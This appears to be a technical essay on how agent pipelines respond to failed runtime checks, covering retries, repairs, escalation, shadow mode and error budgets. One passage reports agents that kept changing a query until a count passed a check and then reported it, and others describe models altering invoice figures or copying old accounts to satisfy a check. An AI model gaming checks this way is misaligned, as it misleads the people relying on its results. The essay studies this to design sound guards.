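People stop responding to warnings after many false ones, but models can disregard even the first warning they see. In the count-check experiments, a warning barely reduced the share of wrong answers, although many agents had noticed it. Dip and colleagues report that 40% of the wrong answers after a warning mentioned it, and that the agents' stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43.

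The agents answered wrongly partly because they assumed they had to give a number. When the prompt allowed the answer "cannot be determined", wrong answers after a warning fell from 70.1% to 18.2%, though the rate ranged from 0% to 59% across models. Newer models were not reliably better. A warning alone reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 59.0% to 63.2%.

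SilentGuard, the system that Dip and colleagues built around their checks, takes this decision away from the model. If a result fails a check, the program repeats the call once. If the new result fails too, the response depends on the check's estimated false alarm rate:

estimated false alarm rate = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

Here n is the number of correct results on which the check has run without a false alarm. If the estimated false-alarm rate is 1% or less, SilentGuard withholds the value. Otherwise it shows the value with a warning. Dip and colleagues assign a false-alarm rate of zero to rules that must hold on any correctly working service, such as the count check. A rule learned from examples needs 98 correct results to reach the 1% threshold, and none of their learned rules had more than 52. SilentGuard therefore withheld values when exact rules failed and showed a warning when learned rules failed.

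Matching the severity of the response to the reliability of the check is sensible, but the false alarm rate alone doesn't fully measure reliability. Precision, the share of alarms that are real failures, also depends on how often failures occur. A false alarm rate estimated from a small sample can also be too low. If a check raises no false alarms on 98 correct results, its true rate could still be about 3%, and it takes 299 such results to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

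Withholding values leaves some questions unanswered. Dip and colleagues calculated that if a quarter of tasks had a fault, agents without a guard would answer 90% of all tasks and get 24.6% of those answers wrong. With SilentGuard, they would answer 67% of tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong. In 100 tasks, that is about 20 fewer wrong answers and only three fewer right ones.

That favorable trade-off applies to faults the count check was designed to detect. On six kinds of fault the researchers wrote after finishing the system, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and right answers fell from 38.9% to 19.0%.

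### Repairs that change the meaning

Changing "damn you!" to "you!" satisfies the rule against swearing but alters the message. Such changes can do harm in an invoice pipeline, where cutting a long note to 250 characters may remove a last sentence such as "Do not pay before June." The shortened note passes the check, so nothing later in the pipeline shows that a sentence is missing.

Dip and colleagues tested a more ambitious repair. When a count failed the check, the program recomputed it by another route and released the new number if that passed. On the faults the repair was designed for, agents answered correctly 57.3% of the time and wrongly 3.0% of the time. With SilentGuard, which never repairs a value, they answered correctly 2.4% of the time and wrongly 1.7% of the time. On the later faults, which were tested without a model, the ranking was less clear.

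| 216 tasks with new kinds of fault | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 84 | 132 | 0 |
| Repair | 79 | 102 | 35 |
| SilentGuard | 41 | 53 | 122 |

The repair program marked 49 of its wrong answers as verified, so a user would have had more reason to trust them than ordinary answers.

Whether to repair an answer or withhold it depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right one does. On the familiar faults, withholding is better only if a wrong answer does at least 44 times as much harm as a right one does good. On the new faults, withholding is better even if the harm is slightly less than the good. A repair is therefore a good response to a fault whose cause the team knows, but a poor one to other faults that trigger the same check.

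### Retries that help and retries that get around the check

The simplest alternative tested against SilentGuard was blind retry, which sends every call twice and uses the second result. Dip and colleagues recorded 39 predictions, each before the planned experiment it concerned, and 26 held. Four of the failed predictions underestimated blind retry on ToolMaze, a benchmark of tasks with several tool calls. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

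| The fault affects | Blind retry | SilentGuard |
|---|---|---|
| The first call only | 60.4% | 47.6% |
| The first two calls | 56.0% | 46.4% |
| Every call | 27.0% | 24.4% |

Blind retry doesn't depend on a check detecting the fault, which probably explains its lead when faults clear quickly. It helps little when faults persist. In the count tasks, where every call had the fault, it left 74.4% of answers wrong, about the same as no guard. It also repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard. A pipeline can get most of the benefit by repeating only calls that read data.

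A re-ask can also teach the model how to get past the check. In one variant, agents could see the count that had failed but could report only a count that had passed. Many of them kept changing the query until a count passed, then reported it even though it answered a different question. This accounted for 130 of the variant's 266 wrong answers. SilentGuard hides the failed count, and only 13 of its 52 wrong answers arose this way.

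A specific error message can help an agent correct a rejected request and reach the right answer. Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation for nine public research services with one filter name slightly wrong. Without a check, 3.5% of the answers were right. One check compared the parameter names in each request with the service's published list and returned the permitted names if it found a mismatch. This raised the share of right answers to 70.8%. Another check only withheld counts that the filter had not affected, and 25.7% of the answers were right. Both checks left about a fifth of the answers wrong, so the difference in right answers came from how often the agent could recover.

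### Escalations and halts

Escalation takes a person's attention, the scarcest resource, so a pipeline can't escalate every rejection. The reviewer needs enough evidence to decide, such as the original invoice beside the extracted figures, and the rule those figures broke.

A person can take hours to review an action, so the program has to be able to pause. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes an agent toolkit that returns a sensitive tool call as a pending request, with the saved state of the run, instead of executing it. A person can approve or reject the request later, and the run continues from the same point. For sensitive cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises refusing the action if the review times out. The same default suits payments, because an unanswered request should not count as approval.

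A halt can leave a job half done. Suppose the agent has marked a purchase order as paid when a check stops the run before the payment goes out. The supplier gets nothing, and the records show nothing owed. If someone restarts the job from the beginning, it may fail because the order is already marked as paid. Running the checks before the first lasting change avoids this, as does saving the state after each step.

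The position of a check also determines whether it runs. In OpenAI's toolkit, a check on the agents' output runs only for the agent that writes the final answer. If another agent makes a payment, the check won't run on it. OpenAI therefore recommends putting the check next to the tool that makes the change.

### Matching the response to the cause

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) tests whether choosing the response by the type of failure works better than using one response for all failures. Its orchestrator, the program that directs an agent's steps, classifies each failure and applies a matching recovery. For example, it repeats a call that timed out, rewrites invalid arguments and fetches outdated information again. It tries local repairs that use few resources before replanning the whole task or referring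 it to a person.

They compared it with plain retries and full replanning on 100 simulated tasks, giving each method the same number of recovery attempts.

| Recovery attempts allowed | Retry only | Full replanning | Response matched to the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.3% | 88.2% | 94.0% |
| 2 | 93.8% | 94.3% | 97.8% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 99.3% | 100.0% |

Matching helps most when few attempts are available. With five attempts, plain retries did nearly as well, partly because the simulator drew the faults afresh on each attempt. Outdated information often disappeared on a retry, though a real service would probably return it again. The simulation therefore overstates how well retries work. It may also overstate how well the matched responses work, because Babu and Agrawal designed both the faults and the recoveries.

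A test with a live model was inconclusive because all three methods completed all 30 of their runs. The main result is evidence that sorting failures can save attempts, but it does not show how many attempts this would save in a real pipeline.

The study also found that a final verification step helped only when faults raised no error. For faults that did raise an error, removing the step left success unchanged at 99.3% and saved one call per task. When tools returned plausible but wrong results, the orchestrator delivered a wrong answer in 17.6% of cases without verification and in none with it. Real verifiers are less accurate than the one in this study, as the judges in the shop experiment showed.

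### A decision procedure

To choose a response, a team can sort the failure by cause, estimate how likely the rejection is to be right, determine whether the next action can be undone, and then pick the adequate response that uses the fewest resources.

| Failure | Next action can be undone | Next action can't be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary fault, such as a timeout | Repeat the request after a wait | Repeat it only with the original idempotency key |
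| Known bug in the validator | Log the message and use the output | Do the same if another check covers the risk, otherwise escalate |
| Fault of form with one possible correction | Repair and check again | Repair and check again |
| Wrong content, and the check is usually right | Re-ask once or twice, then escalate | Escalate |
| Wrong content, but the check is often wrong | Re-ask if errors are expensive, otherwise warn | Escalate, and improve the check |

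If none of these responses resolves the failure, the pipeline should halt work on that item and continue with the others. The row for validator bugs follows Digibee's newer tool, which ignores messages its developers know to be false.

The invoice example shows why it matters whether an action can be undone. A rejected output has a 15% chance of being wrong, a re-ask costs $0.50 and an accountant's review costs $15. Suppose a re-ask corrects half of the wrong outputs and leaves correct ones correct, the check's errors are independent between attempts, and the accountant always decides correctly. The table gives the expected cost per rejected output.

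| Response | If an error costs $200 | If an error costs $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Warn and use the output | $30 | $3,000 |
| Re-ask, and escalate if the new output fails | $3.71 | $152 |
| Escalate immediately | $15 | $15 |

At $200 per error, re-asking first is by far the cheapest option and cuts the accountant's queue from about 140 outputs per working day to about 16. But 0.75% of the re-asked outputs are still wrong and pass the check. If the money can't be recovered, these errors cost far more than the avoided reviews would have. With these figures, immediate escalation becomes cheaper once an error costs more than about $1,700.

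### Three invoices

On the first invoice, the model has copied the date as 31/12/2026, but the schema requires 2026-12-31. Only the format is wrong and there is one possible correction, so code can repair it with very little computation. But the date 03/04/2026 could mean March 4 or April 3. On 132 days of the year, or 36%, swapping the day and month gives another valid date. A repair that always assumes the day comes first would pass the check every time but sometimes give the wrong date. The program should repair a date only if it has one reading or the supplier's usual format is known, and otherwise re-ask the model with the original document.

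On the second invoice, the lines add up to 1,150 but the stated total is 1,250. The check shows that the figures disagree, but not which one is wrong. The model may have misread a line, or the supplier may have made a mistake. Replacing the total with the sum would make the check pass but might underpay the supplier by 100. Nothing has been paid yet, so a re-ask is safe if the message includes the figures that disagree and allows the answer "the invoice itself doesn't add up". Without that option, the model may change a line to make the sum fit. If the second reading gives the same figures, an accountant should ask the supplier.

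The third invoice requests payment to an account that is not in the supplier's records. Suppliers change banks, so most of this check's alarms may be false. But the payment may be impossible to recover, and the pipeline can't verify who owns the account from the information it has. A re-ask might catch a misread digit, but it can't confirm the owner. Listing the known accounts in the error message would be dangerous, because the model could copy an old one to pass the check. The pipeline should hold this payment, continue with the other invoices and ask an accountant to confirm the account through a contact already on file.

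### Introducing a check in shadow mode

The procedure requires an estimate of how often each rule is right, which nobody has for a new rule. In shadow mode, a team runs the check on live outputs and records the results, but the pipeline ignores them. The `noop` action in Guardrails AI does this, much as C++26's observe setting does for assertions. In Redpanda's platform for agents, a policy set to "None" records each match without intervening, and changing the setting to "Block" makes the policy stop the request.

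Suppose the invoice team adds a rule that payment terms can't exceed 60 days. In a month of shadow mode, the rule flags 220 of 10,000 invoices. An accountant reads all 220 and finds that 20 are misread and 200 are correct. The false rejection rate is about 2%, and precision is 9%. Of the 200 false rejections, 150 come from two suppliers whose contracts allow 90 days. Once the rule uses the limit in each supplier's contract, it flags 70 invoices, of which 20 are misread, so precision rises to 29%.

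At that level, re-asking is reasonable but halting is not. The team can raise the severity in stages, starting with re-asks on a small share of invoices. This stage shows how the model responds to the error message and whether retries multiply, which shadow mode can't show. To estimate how many errors the rule misses, the accountant also has to read a sample of the invoices that passed.

In shadow mode, every real error the check detects still goes through. The misread terms in this example do little harm, but letting through payments to unknown accounts for a month could be very expensive. For actions that can't be undone, the team should instead start by sending every flagged case to a person. The reviewers' decisions provide the same measurements, and the team can lower the severity if most of the flags turn out to be false.

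## Setting strictness with service-level objectives and error budgets

A team that has measured a check in shadow mode still has to decide how many false rejections it will accept. Engineers who run large online services make a similar decision about outages. Google's engineers agree on a target in advance, count failures against the allowance it leaves and act when they use it up too quickly.

### Why the target is below 100%

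Google's *Service Level Objectives* defines a service-level indicator as a quantitative measure of some aspect of a service, such as how often its responses succeed. A service-level objective (SLO) is a target for that indicator. Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends dividing good events by total events, so that every indicator runs from 0% to 100%. The error budget is 100% minus the objective. If a service must answer 99.9% of requests successfully and receives 3 million requests in four weeks, it can fail 3,000 of them. An outage that causes 1,500 failures uses half the budget.

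Google considers 100% reliability the wrong target because each further step towards it costs more and helps users less, and because a team that isn't allowed to cause any failures can't change its service. A 100% target also doesn't suit runtime checks, because a check that must never stop a correct invoice has to let every doubtful one through, while catching every wrong invoice would mean sending nearly all invoices to a person.

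Once a team accepts some errors of each kind, it can set a monthly budget for each and adjust strictness to stay within it. Suppose it allows 100 needless halts a month and its checks cause 40. It can add a rule that would cause 50 more. If the checks already cause 130, the team has to loosen a rule or choose a milder response before it adds another rule. Google's *Embracing Risk* treats a reliability target as both a minimum and a maximum, since making a service much more reliable than it needs to be wastes effort. By the same logic, a team that uses little of its halt budget may be able to catch more errors with stricter checks.

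### Two objectives for the invoice pipeline

A limit on needless halts isn't enough, because a team could meet it by removing every check. The invoice team therefore needs a second limit, on errors that escape:

- At most 1% of runs end in a needless halt, meaning that a check stops a correct invoice until a person steps in.
- At most 1% of runs deliver a result with an undetected error.

With 10,000 runs a month, each budget is 100 runs. The checks pass about 50 wrong outputs a month before any retries, so the pipeline should meet the second objective. Google advises starting with a loose target and tightening it later. The team could also track a stricter "aspirational" target, such as 0.1%, without having to act each time the pipeline misses it.

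The halt budget rules out halting at every rejection, which would stop about 2,150 correct invoices a month. Re-asking once before halting would reduce this to about 120, still slightly over budget, and re-asking twice would reduce it to about 6. These figures assume that the checks err at random and that the model's new output is also correct.

### Burn-rate alerts

A monthly count may reveal a problem weeks after it began. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* therefore recommends alerts based on the burn rate, which is how fast a service uses its budget compared with the steady pace that would use exactly all of it by the end of the period:

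burn rate = share of budget spent × (length of period ÷ length of window)

A 30-day period has 720 hours, so spending 2% of the budget in one hour is a burn rate of 0.02 × 720, or 14.4. At that rate, the whole budget would last 50 hours. Google suggests calling an engineer immediately at this rate, or when a service spends 5% of its budget in six hours (a burn rate of 6). If it spends 10% in three days (a burn rate of 1), a ticket for the next working day is enough.

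Google judges an alert by four qualities. Precision is the share of alerts that report a significant event, meaning one that uses a large part of the error budget. Recall is the share of significant events that trigger an alert. Detection time is how long the alert takes to start, and reset time is how long it continues after the problem ends. The table uses an objective of 99.9% over 30 days to show how simpler rules fail on at least one of these.

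| The alert starts when | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The error rate over 10 minutes reaches 0.1% | It can go off 144 times a day while the service meets its objective |
| The error rate over 36 hours exceeds 0.1% | After a total outage, it continues for up to 36 hours |
| The error rate stays above 0.1% for a full hour | A total outage uses 140% of the budget before anyone hears of it |
| The burn rate over one hour exceeds 36 | A burn rate of 35 never triggers it, but uses the whole budget in 20.5 hours |

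Combining several burn rates fixes the last weakness, because the slower alerts catch what the fastest one misses. The long windows still make alerts slow to reset. After a short outage, the average error rate for the past hour can stay high for most of the next hour, so an engineer can't tell from the alert whether the problem is over.

Google solves this by pairing each long window with one about a twelfth as long, such as one hour with five minutes. The alert is active only while the burn rate exceeds the threshold in both windows. The long window shows that the problem is big enough to matter, and the short one shows that it is still going on, so the alert stops about five minutes after the errors do. This method adds more settings to manage, and Google's *How to alert on SLOs* acknowledges that no rule can perfect all four qualities without producing too many alerts.

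### Too few runs for a fast alert

These rules work well for services with heavy traffic, but the invoice pipeline handles only about 14 runs an hour. Two needless halts use 2% of its monthly error budget, so two in one hour reach the 14.4 burn rate and trigger an alert to an engineer.

That will often happen by chance. If the pipeline needlessly halts 1% of runs at random, the most the objective allows, about six of the month's 720 hours will contain two or more needless halts. The five-minute window doesn't help much, because the pipeline handles only about one run in that time and a single needless halt exceeds the threshold.

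Google suggests several remedies for low traffic, and most of them suit the invoice team.

The simplest option is to use a longer window. Spending 5% of the budget in six hours takes five needless halts, which would happen by chance in only about one six-hour period in 600. In an emergency, the longer window delays the alert only slightly. If every run began to halt, the fifth halt would come after about 22 minutes, compared with 9 minutes for the second.

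The team can also create artificial traffic by regularly sending stored invoices with known answers through the pipeline. This detects a change in the model or the checks, but not a new invoice layout that isn't in the stored set. Google warns that successful artificial requests can hide the failures of real ones, so the team should count the two separately.

Another option is to pool related services, such as several departments' invoice pipelines that use the same checks. A complete failure in the smallest department might then go unnoticed, so that department needs its own slower alert.

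Finally, the team can make a single failure matter less. If a halted invoice goes to an accountant the same day and the supplier still gets paid on time, nobody needs to wake an engineer, and the team can reasonably allow more halts.

A loose objective can prevent a fast alert from ever firing. If a service may fail 10% of the time, even a total outage has a burn rate of only 10. An alert threshold of 14.4 can't be reached with any objective below about 93%, so teams that set modest success targets for agents can't copy Google's numbers unchanged.

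Agent pipelines also can't count needless halts immediately, the way a web service counts error codes. The program can record each halt as it happens, but people have to review the case to determine whether the halt was needless. In the meantime, an alert can count all halts and use a threshold above the normal number of justified ones, and the team can correct the budget after the review. Errors that escape the checks give no immediate signal.

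### How many cases to audit

Google describes two ways to measure correctness. A team can feed in data with known answers, or it can sample real cases and work out the right answers by a separate, usually more expensive method. For invoices, the second option means having an accountant compare the finished record with the document.

Auditing rejected outputs gives the precision of the checks. Suppose the accountant reads 200 of the month's 2,925 rejections and finds that 30 were justified. Precision is then about 15% (95% confidence interval roughly 11% to 21%). The other 85%, or about 2,500 a month, are false rejections. Dividing these by the roughly 49,500 correct outputs gives a false rejection rate of 5%. Needless halts are easier to count, because a person has to look at every halted invoice anyway.

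Only an audit of accepted results can show how many errors escape. If a share p of accepted results is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen cases is

(1 − p)^n

To rule out an error rate with 95% confidence, the team needs enough error-free cases that the chance of seeing no errors at that rate is at most 5%. That takes 299 cases for a rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. As an approximation, zero errors in n cases puts the rate below 3 ÷ n with the same confidence.

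These sample sizes are minimums, and they are enough only if the accountant finds no errors. If the accountant finds one error, the team needs about 470 cases to show that the rate is below 1%, and if there are two, it needs about 630. In the invoice example, about 0.5% of runs contain an escaped error, so a sample of 300 has only a 22% chance of containing none. Most audits of that size would fail to show that the pipeline meets its 1% objective, even though it does.

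Audits can also cost more than the errors they measure. At $15 a review, 300 cases cost $4,500 and 3,000 cost $45,000. An escape rate of 0.1% means ten errors a month, which cost $2,000 at $200 each. Verifying that target every month would make no sense. The team could instead audit 300 cases a month and combine ten months of results, as long as the model, the checks and the mix of invoices stay much the same.

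The arithmetic holds only if auditors recognize every error. If they miss 30% of errors, the sample has to be over 40% larger to support the same conclusion. Gurram's study found that close agreement between several auditors doesn't rule out missed errors.

### Choosing a set of checks that fits the budget

The halt budget applies to all the checks together, so a team can't decide on each rule separately. Suppose three candidate rules each halt the run when they reject an output, and no two reject the same invoice.

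| Rule | Errors caught per month | Needless halts per month |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 70 |
| B | 45 | 40 |
| C | 40 | 45 |

Each rule on its own stays within a budget of 100 halts. If the team also needs to catch at least 80 errors, the only option is to use B and C together, which catch 85 errors and cause 85 halts. Rule A catches the most errors of any single rule, but adding either of the others to it would exceed the budget.

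Shankar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SPADE*, stated this as a general problem. Given a collection of candidate checks and a sample of outputs that a developer has labeled good or bad, find the smallest set for which

coverage ≥ α and false failure rate ≤ τ

For a set of checks, coverage is the share of bad outputs that at least one check rejects, and the false failure rate is the share of good outputs that at least one check rejects. As with the five invoice checks, this false failure rate lies between the highest individual rate and the sum of the individual rates, depending on how much the rejections overlap.

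The number of possible sets grows very quickly with the number of candidates, but standard optimization software found a solution in about a second or less for each of the nine pipelines that Shankar and colleagues tested. They required at least 60% coverage and allowed a false failure rate of up to 25%. For comparison, they kept every check whose own false failure rate was within the 25% limit. In four of the nine pipelines, the combined false failure rate of these checks exceeded the limit. The table shows two of those four pipelines.

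| Pipeline and method | Checks kept | Good outputs rejected | Bad outputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outfit suggestions, ceiling for each check | 67 | 88% | 97% |
| Outfit suggestions, ceiling for the set | 40 | 22% | 62% |
| Earnings-call summaries, ceiling for each check | 37 | 67% | 100% |
| Earnings-call summaries, ceiling for the set | 26 | 21% | 98% |

Removing 11 checks eliminated most false failures for the earnings calls and hardly affected coverage, but meeting the ceiling on false failures reduced coverage by a third for the outfits. A team with results like those for the outfits needs more accurate checks, because no selection of its existing ones will keep both false failures and missed failures within a strict limit.

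The set-level method in the table also avoids discarding a check merely because the sample contains no failure of the kind it detects. It tends to drop checks that another selected check makes redundant. This matters because the samples were small, with about 34 bad outputs and 40 good ones per pipeline. Shankar and colleagues measured the error rates on the same examples they had used to choose the checks, so the rates on new outputs may be worse. Samples this small also can't show that a set of checks meets a strict budget. Even if a set rejects none of 40 good outputs, its actual false failure rate could still be about 7%.

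### Objectives for agents in 2025 and 2026

Several groups have begun to write service-level objectives for agents, but most have published designs rather than measurements. In *AgentSLA*, Jouneaux and Cabot (2025) propose a language for writing them. Each metric has a field for its uncertainty, because an agent's results vary from run to run. Developers can also limit how much a metric drifts over time. The software checks that an agreement follows the language's rules, but does not monitor agents. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) likewise argues that a contract for an agent should state how much uncertainty is tolerable and how to measure the coverage of its checks.

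Microsoft's draft specification *Agent SRE Governance* (2025) sets default targets for an agent to complete 99.5% of tasks over 30 days and choose the right tool in 99.9% of calls over seven days. When an agent uses up its error budget, the system can send an alert, freeze new deployments, slow the agent down or cut it off. By default it only sends the alert. Microsoft (2026) lists enforcing service-level objectives as one of its toolkit's protections against cascading failures.

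Two of the draft's defaults show how hard it is to transfer the method. The target for policy compliance is 100%, which leaves an error budget of zero. The draft counts a budget as exhausted once consumption reaches the total, so, as worded, an objective based only on this target has exhausted its budget before the agent does anything. The limit for hallucinations is 5%, as judged by a model. If the judge wrongly flags 6% of good answers, an agent that never hallucinates will exceed the limit.

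*The CASE Framework* (2026) links the error budget to the agent's freedom to act. Invented actions, policy breaches and cost overruns use up the budget. The agent may do more without approval while plenty of the budget remains, and people review more of its decisions as the budget shrinks. In the invoice pipeline, accountants might review more payments after a week with many failures. The framework's three studies compare it with public information about failures, available tools and company practice, so they don't show whether adjusting autonomy reduces errors.

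Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, tested objectives for single tasks on a working data service. Agents based on seven models had to copy a file to another site within 30 seconds. A separate program checked the destination every three seconds to determine whether the task had succeeded. Of 56 runs under normal conditions, 33 succeeded and 23 failed. The researchers then compared four common ways of deciding whether a task is complete.

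| Basis for the decision | Failed tasks accepted (of 23) | Successful tasks not accepted (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 21 | 9 |
| No errors from calls or service monitoring | 14 | 1 |
| A model's reading of the transcript | 0 | 20 |
| One look at the destination when the agent reports | 1 | 0 |

A team with an objective only for escaped errors would have chosen the model that read transcripts, since it let no errors through, but that model also did not accept most of the successful tasks. When the task was to delete a file, it accepted none of 56 runs, although 40 had succeeded. The method that checked the system once, which did well on copying, accepted 9 of the 16 failed deletions. A method that meets both objectives on one task may therefore miss one of them on another.

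In further copying runs, Orzechowski and colleagues let the separate program decide whether a task had succeeded. If it found that the task had failed, the system waited or called the agent again. Half of the 112 runs had an artificial delay. The program eventually accepted 109 runs, and later observations contradicted none of these acceptances. By the researchers' method, zero errors in 109 cases puts the rate of wrong acceptances below 3.4%, which isn't low enough to establish a 1% objective. All 56 runs without the delay finished successfully, 29 of them after a failed first attempt. For the two models with billing records, the extra control raised spending on the model by 5% to 17%.

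The program compared only the size of the copied file, so a corrupted file of the right size would have passed. Orzechowski and colleagues suggest combining verdicts on single tasks into an error budget as a later step, but they have not tested this.

### Objections to budgeting for errors

Correctness is often hard to check. Nobody can look up whether an agent chose the best account for an unusual expense the way they could look up whether a file had arrived. Google says that correctness is "usually not an SRE responsibility to meet", where SRE stands for site reliability engineering, its approach to running services. But a team doesn't need to check every case against an objective, because a random sample is enough to estimate the rate of correct answers. Sampling doesn't help where experts disagree about the right answer. The invoice team can set objectives for the supplier, the total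 and the bank account, which an accountant can verify, and leave the choice of expense account for review.

Rare disasters are a more serious difficulty, because a budget counts a misspelled name and a large payment to a criminal as one error each. In Google's example of an application for managing contacts, engineers should promptly fix a fault that sometimes stops profile pictures from loading, but taking the whole service down is appropriate if the application shows one user's private contacts to another, even if the number of errors is the same. An audit can't provide reassurance about such events either, because showing that a disaster happens in fewer than one run in 100,000 would take about 300,000 audited runs without one, or 30 months of the pipeline's entire output.

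Errors of this kind therefore need a rule outside the budget. The pipeline should hold every payment to an unknown account, even if the team has used up its budget for needless halts. These holds shouldn't count against that budget, or the team would have a reason to weaken its most important check. They still take up accountants' time, so the team should track them separately and keep the category small.

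The third objection is that a team can silence its alerts by loosening the target. Google lets teams loosen a target, and recommends it when a service misses the target but users are satisfied. If a service meets its target and users are unhappy, the target should be tighter. But the people who benefit from a looser target shouldn't change it alone. At Google, product managers, developers and operators agree on the target, and a neutral monitoring system measures whether the service meets it.

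A written policy makes unannounced changes harder. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) requires a team that has exceeded its error budget over the past four weeks to stop all releases except urgent fixes and security updates. If one incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team has to investigate it and address the root cause. Disputes about the calculation go to the chief technology officer, and the document names its approver and its next review date.

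The freeze makes sense for Google because changes cause roughly 70% of its outages. An agent pipeline can get worse without any release, for instance when a provider changes the model, so its policy also needs a response that limits harm directly. If the invoice team exceeds its escape budget, it could have accountants review more payments until the cause is clear. If it exceeds its halt budget, it could stop adding rules until it has corrected the ones that cause most of the needless halts.

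Having two objectives also makes it harder to loosen a check unnoticed. If a developer relaxes a rule to reduce halts and more errors escape, the audit of accepted invoices can reveal it. This works only while someone pays for the audit, which is easy to cut because no alarm goes off when it stops. The policy should therefore count a skipped audit as a missed objective.
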